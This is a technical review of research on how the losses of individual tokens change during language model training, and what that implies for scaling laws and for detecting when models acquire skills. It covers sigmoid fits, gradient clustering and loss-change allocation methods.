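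The losses of individual tokens also rose and fell suddenly, and many of these changes recurred across runs. In one example, the model had to predict "lane" after "fast" in a text about fastlane, an app-building tool. Because the text came in a different order in each run, a particular batch of documents can't have caused the recurring changes. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model can learn some things only after it has learned others.

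Sudden rises in loss were common among some tokens that the model eventually predicted very well. The researchers looked at 269 tokens that were in both the 5% with the lowest final loss and the 5% with the most forgetting during training. For 92% of them, the loss suddenly rose by more than 2.5 bits (1.7 nats) and later recovered. A rise that large makes the correct token less than a fifth as probable as before.

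Automatic methods for dating a drop in loss can also assign a date to a token the model never learned. Chang and colleagues dated learning to the first point at which a token's smoothed loss curve was halfway between random guessing and the curve's own minimum. They then examined 122 tokens that had some of the earliest dates but were very improbable given the four tokens before them. For 96% of them, the loss never got more than 5% better than random guessing. The model had never learned these tokens, and the method had found the midpoint of a tiny dip. An early-warning system that searches millions of tokens for drops would need to ignore those below a minimum size to avoid this mistake.

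In earlier work, two of the same researchers fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to each word's average loss over all its uses. The loss curves for single tokens in context had too many peaks and dips for a sigmoid, so the researchers fitted a flexible curve with 25 segments instead.

### Fitting a sigmoid to every token

Wang and colleagues went back to sigmoids, on a much larger scale. They considered three possible reasons for the power law in the mean loss. The training procedure might produce it, each token's loss might follow a power law of its own, or the model might learn different tokens at different times. They favour the third explanation, and describe the loss on token $i$ as

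$$\ell_i(a) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\left[1-\sigma\big(\lambda_i(a-\tau_i)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $a$ is the quantity that grows, such as the number of training steps. The loss starts near $\ell_i^{\text{post}}+\Delta_i$ and ends near $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$, so $\Delta_i$ is the size of the drop. The learning time $\tau_i$ is the value of $a$ at which the drop is half complete, and $\lambda_i$ is the sharpness of the drop. The middle 80% of the drop takes about $4.4/\lambda_i$.

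For example, suppose a token has a final loss of 1 nat, a drop of 3 nats, a learning time of 50,000 steps and a sharpness of 0.001 per step. Its loss is 3.7 at step 47,800, 2.5 at step 50,000 and 1.3 at step 52,200. The loss changes little before step 47,800 or after step 52,200.

The speed at which the loss falls is then a bell-shaped curve, which Wang and colleagues call a learning pulse:

$$-\frac{d\ell_i}{da} \approx \lambda_i\,\Delta_i\,s_i\,(1-s_i)$$

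where $s_i$ is the share of the drop that is complete at point $a$. The pulse peaks at the learning time, when $s_i$ is one half, and the area under it equals the size of the drop. In the example it peaks at 0.00075 nats per step. Averaging the pulses of all tokens gives the speed at which the mean loss falls.

Next comes the main simplification. Wang and colleagues shift every pulse to the same centre and average them, which gives a single template, $g$. They then count how many tokens have their learning time at each point in training. This distribution, $p(\tau)$, is the learning-time spectrum. If the template is a good enough substitute for the individual pulses,

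$$-\frac{dL}{da} \approx \int p(\tau)\,g(a-\tau)\,d\tau$$

The mean loss falls quickly when the losses of many tokens are dropping at once, and slowly when few are. If the number of tokens learned at each point in training declines over time as a power law, the mean loss also follows a power law.

They first tested this on the checkpoints of their 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on a mixture of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. The average of the fitted sigmoids closely matched the measured mean loss. When they divided tokens into 40 groups by learning time, the average pulses of the groups had similar shapes. The learning-time spectrum was close to a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer later. Combining this spectrum with the template reproduced the measured speed of the mean loss.

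They then repeated the analysis on their runs with different amounts of data and model sizes, tuning the settings for each amount and size. The method again reproduced how the mean loss changed.

Most of these runs trained mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. To check whether this mattered, Wang and colleagues trained 19-million-parameter models that use the whole network for every token, with four combinations of training data and tokenizer. The reconstruction had an $R^2$ of 0.955 to 0.988, where 1 would be a perfect match.

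On average, the model learned tokens in books, papers and general web text first, then mathematics and factual knowledge, then question answering and explicit reasoning, and finally code. It learned rare tokens later than common ones, and tokens that need more context later than those that need less. The researchers measured the context a token needs as the amount of preceding text the model required to recover 90% of its full predictive performance on that token. Learning times kept increasing even beyond 256 tokens of context.

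These are averages over very mixed groups. Code contains many easy tokens, such as closing brackets, so we can't infer from the mean learning time of all its tokens when a model becomes able to write a working program.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) also focuses on context length. In its theory, a model needs a minimum amount of data before it can use context of a given length, and longer contexts need more data. Researchers can split the mean loss into one curve for each context length, and these curves should have the same shape after rescaling. This is an intermediate position between a loss that falls in steps and one that declines smoothly. The model starts to use each context length at a different point, but the theory doesn't require indivisible skills.

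Wang and colleagues also tested their method on a task where sharp drops are easy to see. They trained a small Transformer to evaluate arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, with 23 possible answers, and scored only its final answer. For most examples, the loss stayed near the guessing level of $\ln 23 = 3.1$ nats and then dropped to almost zero. The model learned short expressions first. When all lengths were equally common, the mean loss fell in nearly a straight line instead of following the usual power law. This is good evidence that the spread of learning times can determine the shape of the mean loss.

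The arithmetic task also shows how far learning times carry over to another run. The researchers trained the model on two different mixtures of expression lengths and compared the order in which it learned the same test examples. The correlation was 0.87, but it covers only the 5,955 of 10,000 examples that had a measurable learning time in both runs. The order was also less consistent for examples that the model learned later, which is unhelpful for forecasting because a warning would be most useful for those examples.

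### Steps or power laws?

*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*, a paper from a workshop at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, reports the losses of single validation tokens when OLMo-2, an open language model, was trained on different amounts of text. The loss curves varied greatly and were often noisy, and no single formula obviously fitted them all. However, power laws fitted a substantial fraction of tokens well. The mean loss followed a clean power law only when it was taken over enough tokens.

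The two studies agree that the mean loss is much more regular than the losses of single tokens, but they disagree about whether a single token's loss can follow a power law. Wang and colleagues reject this based on example curves, including 50 taken from all stages of training but selected for a strong signal. They don't compare how well sigmoids and power laws fit each token's loss. They also use power laws to extrapolate the loss on whole text samples, which is consistent with their theory because a sample averages over many tokens.

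Sigmoid fits are weak evidence for steps, because a sigmoid always has a drop in it. If a token's loss declined in a straight line throughout training, the fitted curve would still have a learning time, somewhere near the middle, and a low sharpness. A learning time is therefore little evidence of a step. To judge whether the loss fell in a step, we need to know how sharp the fitted drop is and whether another curve would fit better. Wang and colleagues say that they use the sigmoid as a simple way to find the main drop in a noisy curve, and don't claim that it matches the curve's exact shape.

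The drops are also smaller than the word "step" suggests. In the real-text experiment, the median drop was 0.815, which multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 2.3, for example from 10% to 23%. In the arithmetic task, the probability of the right answer rises from about 4% to nearly 100%. Some real tokens can never get close to 100%, because the text could have continued in several ways. Others may be polygenic, and improve further before or after the drop identified by the sigmoid fit.

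A match between the reconstructed and measured mean loss doesn't show that the drops are sharp either, because broad declines at less scattered times can give the same mean as sharp drops at more scattered times. Suppose learning times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10,000 steps, and each pulse is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 steps. The mean loss would fall in the same way if the standard deviations were 8,000 steps for the learning times and about 6,100 for the pulses.

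Wang and colleagues measured the template and the learning times on individual tokens, so they couldn't freely adjust one to compensate for the other. This also means that the evidence for sharpness comes only from the individual fits, not from the reconstruction. If errors in the fits are as likely to be too high as too low, they cancel in the average, so the reconstruction can closely match the mean loss even if many of the fits are poor. The $R^2$ of 0.955 to 0.988 supports the more limited conclusion that explaining how quickly the mean loss falls requires knowing when the losses of different tokens fall, but hardly requires knowing how the shapes of those falls differ.

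The similarity of the pulses is harder to interpret. For each of seven kinds of text, the average pulse had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the overall template (1 means the same shape). Code had slightly larger and sharper drops than average, and English factual text had broader ones. But if each pulse comes from a fitted sigmoid, it is a symmetrical bell curve, and averages of many such curves will look much the same.

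The template of Wang and colleagues also conflicts with theory. It moves along the axis without stretching, so a drop at step 100,000 would take about as many steps as one at step 10,000. In the model by Nam and colleagues, a skill that takes ten times as long to arrive has a drop ten times as wide. Late drops in language models may really be sharper than the theory implies, or noise and checkpoint spacing may partly determine the fitted widths, which would make early and late drops look more alike.

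### Smooth curves that add up to a power law

The mean loss can follow a power law even if no token's loss drops suddenly and skill frequencies don't follow a power law. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, start from the softmax, the operation that turns a network's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. To give one token a probability near 1, the network has to score it much higher than the others. The larger the overall spread of the scores, $\beta$, the more confident the predictions are.

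Most of the remaining loss comes from close calls, in which the scores of the two leading candidates are almost the same. Doubling $\beta$ doubles the gap between them, so roughly half as many inputs remain undecided. The mean loss is therefore proportional to $1/\beta$. Training increases $\beta$ at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is $1/\beta^2$, and so

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \propto \frac{1}{\beta^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta \propto t^{1/3} \quad\Rightarrow\quad L \propto t^{-1/3}$$

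where $t$ is training time, measured as the sum of the step sizes so far. When Liu and colleagues fitted the losses of Pythia and OLMo checkpoints with a power law plus a constant, the exponents were close to one third. This is far above the 0.037 to 0.06 that the table of exponents gives for Pythia, probably in large part because they first subtract the constant, the loss that further training can't remove.

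Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) extended the argument to attention in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*. Attention is the part of a Transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use, and it contains softmaxes of its own. In Pythia's largest model, they found that some attention scores were still growing late in training, at about the predicted rate, while the scores for the next token were not. They also trained a 160-million-parameter model to match another model's raw scores, which removes the final softmax from the objective. The loss still had a tail with an exponent near one third, so the final softmax can't be the only cause.

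*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) describes another way the total loss can fall smoothly. Each feature's contribution to the loss decays exponentially at its own rate, and in the middle of training the total follows a power law.

These accounts differ in how long a single loss takes to fall, which researchers can measure. The table compares when the fall is 10% complete with when it is 90% complete. For the softmax account, the table uses an input with two candidate answers whose scores differ by $\beta d$. The loss is then $\ln(1+e^{-\beta d})$, and $\beta$ grows as $t^{1/3}$. The table assumes a constant step size.

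| Account | Shape on an ordinary time axis | Time at 90% divided by time at 10% | If 10% is complete at step 10,000, 90% is complete at |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped growth of a skill (Nam and colleagues, initial strength 0.001) | plateau, then a drop | 1.9 | step 19,000 |
| Exponential decay | fastest at the start | 22 | step 220,000 |
| Growing confidence in a softmax | fastest at the start, with a very long tail | about 6,000 | about step 60 million |

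On a logarithmic time axis, all three look like a plateau, a drop and another plateau, so an S-shape on such a chart is evidence of a step only if it is also narrow. On a linear axis, only the first starts with a plateau. A fall that takes 6,000 times as long to finish as to begin would cover almost an entire training run, and a power law might fit any part of it about as well as the true formula.

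Both accounts can also be true. A model might suddenly learn which answer is right, which would lower the loss in a step, and then slowly raise the probability it gives that answer. Then a sigmoid would fit the first part of the curve and a power law might fit the rest.

### What would settle the dispute

Noise can look like a step in a loss curve. Every noisy curve has a largest drop somewhere, and a fitted sigmoid that can be centred anywhere will tend to centre on it. If researchers align thousands of these curves at their largest drops and average them, the average will drop in the middle even if the original curves only moved at random. Repeating the run is the best protection, because random noise wouldn't put the drop in the same place twice. Wang and colleagues show examples of tokens whose drops come at similar times in three runs.

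Checkpoint spacing matters most early in training. At step 2,000 of a Pythia run, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which is half the training so far. By Nam and colleagues' formula, a drop in loss centred there would last about 1,300 steps, so it would look like a jump from one checkpoint to the next. Chang and colleagues' spacing is better for tracking such drops, because a drop over which training time doubles covers about 28 of their late checkpoints.

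Kangaslahti and colleagues grouped tokens with similar loss curves and found breakthroughs in the ordinary losses only very early in training. They found later ones only after splitting each token's loss into components, so a real breakthrough may not be visible in a token's total loss.

A proper test would fit every token's curve with several formulas, including one sigmoid, two sigmoids, an exponential and a power law with a floor. Formulas with more adjustable numbers automatically fit better, so they should be compared on data not used for fitting, ideally from a second run with a different seed. If a token's loss really drops suddenly at step 60,000, a sigmoid fitted to the first run should predict the second run better than a smooth decline does, and if the apparent drop was noise, it should predict it worse.

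The test also needs a control. Researchers could generate smoothly declining curves, add noise like that in real token losses, and run the same procedure on them. The share of these curves that the procedure classified as steps would be its false-alarm rate.

Finally, the result should include both the share of tokens that have steps and the share of the total improvement those tokens account for. Steps in only 5% of tokens would not explain scaling laws, but they could be very useful for early warning if those tokens included the ones that depend on important skills.

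Much of this is possible now because Wang and colleagues have published the loss curves of 1 million tokens along with their fitting code, and Chang and colleagues have released the code for their five-run study. There is strong evidence that models learn different tokens at different and fairly repeatable times, and that some losses change suddenly. It is not known whether most losses do.

### Gains that cancel out

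A rare skill affects too few tokens to visibly change the mean loss. Changes that affect a large share of tokens can also be hidden in the mean if improvements on some tokens offset declines on others. For example, if the loss falls by 2 nats on 1% of tokens and rises by 2 nats on another 1%, the mean does not change.

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how often this happens. Let $\delta_i$ be the change in the loss on token $i$ between two checkpoints. The average size of the changes, ignoring their direction, is

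$$M = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}} |\delta_i|$$

and the share that cancels out is

$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \delta_i\right|}{\sum_i |\delta_i|}$$

$D$ is 0 if every loss moves in the same direction and 1 if the increases and decreases cancel completely. The size of the change in the mean loss is $M(1-D)$. If four losses change by −3, +2, −1 and +1 nats, then $M$ is 1.75 nats and $D$ is 6/7, so the mean falls by 0.25 nats.

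The researchers trained models of 14 million to 472 million parameters. Early in every run, at around step 4,600 to 6,000, the loss abruptly began to fall more slowly, which they call loss deceleration. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the loss curve looks like two straight lines that meet at a bend. After the bend, doubling the number of training steps lowered the loss by about 0.9% in the smallest model and 2.4% in the largest.

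The slowdown could occur because individual losses change less or because their changes cancel more. To find out, Mircea and colleagues compared each checkpoint with one at twice as many steps. Over the slowdown, $M$ fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which alone would slow progress by a factor of 1.5, while $D$ rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which alone would slow it by a factor of 10. They call this state zero-sum learning, because the model can hardly improve on some tokens without getting worse on others.

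When $M$ is 0.5 and $D$ is 0.95, the mean loss falls by only 0.025 nats. Averaged over all tokens, the tokens that improve lower the loss by about 0.26 nats, and the tokens that get worse raise it by about 0.24, which cancels more than 90% of the improvement.

Some of this cancellation may not reflect real learning and forgetting. If the loss on each token fluctuates randomly from one checkpoint to the next, the increases and decreases also cancel, and $D$ is high even if the model has stopped learning. Mircea and colleagues found that $D$ was lower when the checkpoints were further apart, so some of the cancellation is short-lived.

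They also have evidence that tokens conflict with each other. A token's gradient gives the change in the parameters that would alter its loss fastest. During the slowdown, the gradients of different tokens came to oppose each other almost completely, so updates that helped some tokens hurt others. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unclear how these single updates relate to changes over thousands of steps. The runs by Chang and colleagues give some evidence about the longer changes, because the rises in loss recurred with a different seed and a different order of text, and random fluctuations would not.

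Some conflict between token losses is unavoidable because the same words can have different continuations. If one document continues "She ordered a cup of" with "tea" and another with "coffee", raising the probability of "tea" may lower that of "coffee". A rise in the loss on one of these tokens doesn't mean the model has got worse overall.

A rising loss can even be a sign of progress. Xia and colleagues generated text to which their smallest model assigned a higher probability than a much larger one did. The sentences were grammatical but made little sense, such as "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great". The 1.3-billion-parameter model's loss on such text fell early in training and later rose, as its predictions came to reflect how rarely people write this way.

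The simplest form of the quantization model doesn't allow for long rises in a token's loss. The model could explain some of them if a new skill can replace an older rule that happened to predict some tokens better.

A monitoring system that recorded only the main drop in each token's loss would miss a later reversal, which may be the clearest sign that the model has changed how it makes the prediction. A single sigmoid can describe one fall or one rise, but not a loss that falls, rises by 2 nats and falls again. In these experiments, rises and falls cancelled less in larger models after the slowdown, so the mean may hide somewhat less of this kind of change as models grow.

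## Grouping tokens that depend on the same skill

A sharp drop in the loss on one token is weak evidence that a model has learned a skill, even if the drop lasts, partly because it may be noise. In the real-text experiment by Wang and colleagues, the loss curves were noisy and did not always fall, so the researchers allowed their fitted curves to rise as well as fall. If noise alone produced a convincing drop in one token out of every 1,000, a search through a million tokens would find about 1,000 false drops.

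Averaging the loss over several tokens reduces the noise. Suppose the loss on each token fluctuates by about 0.8 nats between checkpoints. If the fluctuations are independent, the mean over 100 tokens fluctuates by about 0.08 nats, so a drop of 0.8 nats that all 100 share is easy to see. In practice, averaging helps less than this because each training step changes the predictions for many tokens at once, so the fluctuations are not fully independent.

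A drop in loss on a single token can also have several causes. In the sum 907 + 526 = 1433, an example from Kangaslahti and colleagues, the loss on the first digit of the answer could fall because the model has learned that a number comes next, that answers to such sums often start with 1, or how to add. Other sums help distinguish these causes, since only a model that can add will predict all the digits of their answers well.

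The hard part is finding the tokens that depend on the same skill. Researchers can choose them by hand, cluster tokens by their loss curves or gradients, or split each token's loss into parts and cluster the parts.

### Choosing the classes by hand

The simplest approach is to label tokens by kind, such as nouns, digits or copied phrases, and average the loss on each kind. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, did this for two of Ai2's 7-billion-parameter models, Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid. Olmo 3 is a Transformer, whose attention layers can use information from any earlier token. Olmo Hybrid replaces most of the attention layers with recurrent layers, which process tokens in order and keep a fixed-size memory. The two models had closely matched training data and the same kind of training, so differences between them are mostly due to their design.

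For each token, the researchers subtracted the hybrid's loss from the Transformer's. They used software to label each word of prose with its part of speech, and each piece of code or web page with a category such as comment, name or bracket. They then matched the labels to tokens by their position in the text, since a tokenizer may split one word into several tokens.

The hybrid's loss was lower by 0.0384 nats on content words (mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and by 0.0238 nats on function words such as "the" and "of". The difference on content words means that the hybrid gave the correct token about 1.04 times as much probability. On tokens that completed a repeat of an earlier sequence, the advantage shrank towards zero as the repeated sequence got longer.

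Averages like these can mislead because the classes also differ in other ways. Content words are rarer than function words, for example, so the hybrid might just be better at rare words. Li and Merrill used a regression to control for frequency, difficulty, position and repetition, and the hybrid's advantage was still larger on content words. They also compared opening and closing brackets, which look alike, but a closing bracket usually depends on an opening one that the model can look up. The hybrid's advantage was smaller on closing brackets in all seven kinds of text they tested, and the Transformer predicted them better than the hybrid in artificial texts written to test this skill.

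The same labels are useful during training. The researchers followed a Transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent model, each with 1 billion parameters. Across all tokens, the Transformer and the hybrid never differed by more than about 0.06 nats in loss. On ten classes of words, excluding repeated sequences, the largest difference was about 0.12 nats. This difference is larger partly because the classes were chosen as those where the larger hybrid had the biggest advantage.

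The recurrent model's mean loss was close to the Transformer's, but it was better on the ten classes of words and 0.10 to 0.20 nats worse on tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence. These differences cancelled out in the mean. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) calls a single overall loss "too blunt" for comparing the two designs. Separate averages require almost no extra computation, because developers already compute every token's loss to get the mean.

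Hand-made classes take few resources to make, are easy to interpret and stay the same in every run. But they can reveal only the skills that someone thought to label, and a label describes the text, not how the model predicts it. When "the United States of America" appears in a document for the second time, the last word counts as a repeat, but a model could predict it without looking back at the first occurrence. For this reason, Li and Merrill treat repeated sequences as only a weak sign of copying. Another problem is that a broad class such as nouns covers thousands of skills, which a model may learn at different times.

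### Clustering the loss curves

If tokens that depend on the same skill improve together, an algorithm can look for them without anyone naming the skill. The algorithm takes the loss on each token at every checkpoint, so with 143 checkpoints each token has a list of 143 losses, and it groups tokens whose lists are similar. Kangaslahti and colleagues used HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of similar lists and leaves the remaining tokens out as outliers. The groups have no names, so someone has to read the examples in each group to find out what they have in common.

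This method can group tokens from unrelated skills if the model learns those skills at the same time. In the earlier example of 1,000 skills, the loss on seven skills dropped between each pair of checkpoints, so timing could not separate them. A second run with another seed might separate some of the seven. The method can also split up tokens that share a skill, because some are harder for other reasons and have different loss curves. A polygenic token, which depends on several skills, goes into only one group although it belongs in several.

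Wang and colleagues' 40 groups have the first of these problems. Each group contains tokens that the model learned at about the same time, but those tokens may depend on different skills.

Learning times are still useful for choosing training data. Wang and colleagues used a 290-million-parameter model to estimate them for 1 billion candidate tokens. They ranked texts by the share of tokens that the model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, then repeated that part of training with more of the highest-ranked texts and fewer of the lowest-ranked. Validation loss fell 11% faster, and they did not need to know which skills the texts taught.

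### Clustering the gradients

A loss curve contains information about when a model learned to predict a token, while a gradient contains some information about how it makes the prediction. The gradient of a token's loss has one number for each parameter, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in that parameter. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, their gradients should be large in the same places and point in similar directions. Michaud and colleagues turned this idea into a method called Quanta Discovery from Gradients:

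1. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of the loss on each token, and divide it by its own length to get $\hat g_i$. Without this step, tokens with large gradients would dominate.
2. For each pair of tokens, calculate the angular similarity

$$s_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\arccos(\hat g_i \cdot \hat g_j)}{\pi}$$

which is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposite.

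3. Apply spectral clustering, which treats the tokens as a network with links of strength $s_{ij}$ and divides the network where the links are weak. The user chooses the number of clusters.

The researchers ran the method on 10,000 tokens with the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters. They used only tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats, which means the model gave the correct token a probability above 90%. If a model can't predict a token, it has no mechanism for the method to find, and the researchers also suspected that very easy tokens were more likely to depend on a single skill. They left out tokens that the model could predict by copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the text, because these were very common and hard to cluster.

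With 400 clusters, many but not all of the groups made sense. In most groups, the model was predicting the same token each time, usually for the same reason. One group, however, contained the next number in a sequence, and the numbers differed between examples, so sorting tokens by word would not have found it. The method also worked on a model trained on simple children's stories. One cluster from that model contained the word "time" after "Once upon a", so similar gradients can reflect a stock phrase as well as a general rule.

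Michaud and colleagues then compared the sizes of the clusters with their theory. If the frequencies of quanta follow a power law, so should the cluster sizes. Pythia's exponent for model size, 0.083, implies a slope of −1.08 on a chart of size against rank with logarithmic axes. The measured slope was −1.24. Put another way, the cluster ranked 1,000th should be about one twelfth the size of the one ranked 100th, but the measurement implies about one seventeenth. (They combined the results for several numbers of clusters, which is why the ranks go beyond 400.)

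The researchers put the uncertainty at at least 0.2, so the result is consistent with the theory but also with many other slopes. On the parity task, where they had set the true slope to −1.4, the method gave about −1.1. That error of 0.3 is almost twice the gap between −1.24 and −1.08. The sample is also unrepresentative, because it contains only tokens that a very small model already predicts well.

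The amount of computation required is another obstacle. The 10,000 tokens form about 50 million pairs, and comparing them took a few hours on one high-end processor. Ten million tokens would form about 50 trillion pairs, and each gradient in a current model would have billions of entries. Michaud and colleagues describe the method as neither very principled nor scalable.

The method only works on tokens the model already predicts well, so it can't find a skill the model hasn't learned yet. For early warning, this limitation matters even more than the amount of compute the method needs. Researchers could find a cluster in a finished model and check earlier checkpoints to see when the loss on its tokens fell, but this would only date the skill after the model had learned it.

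### Using groups to change training

Groups of examples could also be used to slow down sudden gains in ability. Grouped loss is a proposal to replace the ordinary mean loss in training with

$$L = \sum_g \ell_g^2$$

where $\ell_g$ is the mean loss on group $g$. Squaring gives the groups with the highest losses more influence. If two groups have equally large gradients, one with a loss of 3 nats affects the next update three times as much as one with a loss of 1. The model should then improve at similar rates on all groups, instead of perfecting its poetry while it still can't multiply. The hope is that dangerous skills would develop gradually, which would make them easier to notice.

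If people chose the groups, they would have to foresee every dangerous skill. The proposal avoids this by clustering examples with similar gradients. Developers would have to update the clusters as the model learned, and there is no principled way to choose how many to use. Too many would limit each group to a very narrow task, but with too few, a narrow skill can still appear suddenly inside a broad group. One variant finds the main directions among the gradients and lets each example belong to several of them to different degrees, which would suit polygenic tokens better.

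One objection to the proposal is that skills combine. A model that gets steadily better at adding numerals and at turning number words into numerals might still become able to add numbers written as words quite suddenly. But if the model can combine the two skills as soon as it has them, the combined skill should improve only somewhat more sharply than the parts. For example, a model that gets each part right half the time should get the combination right about a quarter of the time.

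More seriously, equalizing the groups could change what the model learns. Ordinary text has a few very common patterns and many rare ones, and there is evidence that this unevenness helps models learn to pick up new tasks from examples in a prompt. A model trained on a more balanced mixture could have the same mean loss but lack this ability. A little ordinary training might then quickly restore it, so a developer could release a model that seemed safe and someone else could restore the missing skills. Grouped loss therefore looks like a brittle safeguard, and it might reduce performance too much for competing developers to accept. Monitoring the groups' losses without training on them avoids these problems because it leaves the model unchanged.

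### Splitting the loss on each token

The method of Kangaslahti and colleagues allows a token to belong to several groups. It builds on an earlier technique, loss change allocation, which divides a change in loss between two checkpoints among the model's parameters. For one token, the formula is

$$\ell_i(\theta_{t+1}) - \ell_i(\theta_t) \approx \sum_j \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \theta_j}\left(\theta_{t+1,j} - \theta_{t,j}\right)$$

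Here $\theta_{t,j}$ is the value of parameter $j$ at checkpoint $t$. Each term is a slope multiplied by a distance. If one parameter increases by 0.1 where the slope is −3, and another increases by 0.2 where the slope is 1, their contributions are −0.3 and +0.2 nats. The loss falls by only 0.1 nats, although both contributions are larger than that in magnitude.

A single parameter rarely corresponds to a recognizable skill. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore use directions, in which many parameters change together in fixed proportions. They call the method projection-oriented loss change allocation, or POLCA. If $b$ is a direction of length 1, its contribution to the change in the loss on token $i$ is approximately

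$$\left(b \cdot \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)\right)\left(b \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)\right)$$

The first factor is the slope of the token's loss in that direction, and the second is how far the model moved in it. The second factor is the same for all tokens, so they differ only in their slopes. The full formula also corrects for curvature, but this makes little difference. Adding up the contributions from the start of training gives the projected loss, which is a separate curve for each token in each direction.

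The directions come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the mean loss with respect to the parameters. At regular intervals, the researchers find the direction in which the mean loss curves most sharply, among those at right angles to the directions they already have. After training, they discard any direction whose contributions raised the mean loss overall, because it probably reflects back-and-forth movement rather than learning. For each remaining direction, they remove the tokens whose projected loss rose and cluster the rest with HDBSCAN.

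### Finding the carry in an addition

The first experiment with POLCA used a small Transformer with 9 million parameters, which learned to add three-digit numbers over 10,000 training steps. The test set had 1,250 sums with 5,000 answer digits in total, and POLCA used 50 directions.

Each digit of the answer has a place, such as tens or hundreds, and may also receive a carry. In 907 + 526, the units add up to 13, so the model has to write 3 and carry 1 into the tens. The tens then add up to 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, with nothing to carry. The hundreds add up to 14, so the model has to write 4 and carry 1 into the thousands. Only the tens and thousands digits of 1433 therefore receive a carry.

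When the researchers clustered the raw losses, the groups matched digit places quite well, because the model learned different places at different times. But the groups did not separate digits that received a carry from those that didn't. The purity of a group is the share of its digits that received a carry, and the best group from raw loss had a purity of 0.514. That is barely better than chance, because 45% of tens digits and 49.5% of hundreds digits receive a carry if the digits in the sums are random. With POLCA, the best group had a purity of 0.973.

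The comparison below leaves out groups that mostly concern the thousands digit, where the carry only determines whether the digit is 0 or 1. The third column gives the share of carry digits in the purest group. The last column gives the share of groups with a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the mean loss had levelled off.

| What the researchers clustered | Best carry purity | Carry digits in that group | Groups with a late breakthrough |
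|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 0.514 | 77.1% | 0% |
| Change in raw loss | 0.524 | 95.8% | 0% |
| Loss change allocation, 50 single parameters | 0.792 | 77.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 65.5% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with the checkpoints shuffled when choosing directions | 0.856 | 69.9% | 30.4% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 73.6% | 35.5% |

Labelling the carries by hand would not have solved the problem, because even the average loss curves of digits with and without a carry were not clearly different. This is probably because both kinds of digit require the model to determine whether to add a carry. A model that can't yet do this might assign equal probability to 2 and 3 for the tens digit of 907 + 526, and it would split its probability the same way in sums with no carry. When it learned the rule, the loss would fall by about 0.69 nats in both cases.

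This also suggests a less impressive explanation for POLCA's success. Movement in some direction might make the model carry more often in every sum, which would lower the loss on digits that receive a carry and raise it on the others. The method would then remove the others, leaving a group made up almost entirely of carry digits. But the direction would represent a general tendency to carry, not the ability to tell when a carry is needed.

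### The Wikipedia model

The second test used a 40-million-parameter model trained on about 115 million tokens of English Wikipedia. Nobody knows the full list of skills in ordinary text, so the researchers labelled the clusters by grammar. For each predicted token and the three tokens before it, they looked for a small set of parts of speech that covered at least 70% of the examples in a cluster. A label counted as simple if it needed no more than two parts of speech. They then refined the labels by reading the ten examples closest to the middle of each cluster.

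The analysis started with 30 directions and discarded 4. Of the remaining 26, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, the method separated noun phrases that rename something, such as "the capital of France" after "Paris", from similar phrases in lists. The projected loss rose for one of these groups and fell for the other.

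These clusters look meaningful, but the labelling rule is lenient. Nouns and punctuation marks are so common that some random groups of tokens would probably also get a simple label at one of the four positions. The result of 22 out of 26 would be more convincing if it were compared with the result for random groups of the same size.

Clustering the raw losses revealed much less. The only skill the researchers identified was continuing a noun that the tokenizer had split into pieces, and the breakthroughs all came very early in training. Together with the addition results, this suggests that plain token losses, even when grouped, may not reveal skills that a model learns later. *Quiet feature learning in algorithmic tasks* (2026) supports this with its finding that models developed internal features they needed for a task before their loss on it began to fall.

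### What a hidden breakthrough can mean

Projected loss can drop suddenly while the raw loss on a token stays smooth. In that case, the probability of the correct token has not jumped, and movement in other directions must have offset the drop, so the drop alone does not show that the model has gained a capability. It could mark a change in how the model makes the prediction, perhaps before any visible improvement. It could also be an artefact, since any smooth curve can be written as the sum of two jagged ones. A good test would be to undo the model's movement in the direction thought to represent carrying. If the direction does represent carrying, the model should start to make mistakes on sums that require it but still get other sums right.

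The score that dates breakthroughs has problems of its own. For a curve $f$, it picks the checkpoint $t$ that maximizes

$$\left[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)\right] - \left[f(t) - f(t-\Delta)\right]$$

where $\Delta$ is 100 steps in the addition experiment. Like a sigmoid fit, the score gives a date even if nothing happened, and on a flat, noisy curve that date would be random. The average over many such curves in a 10,000-step run would be around step 5,000, which would count as a hidden breakthrough because it is after step 1,000. The result for random directions is some reassurance, since only 3.1% of their groups had late breakthroughs. But directions with high curvature may be noisier than random ones, so this is not a complete control.

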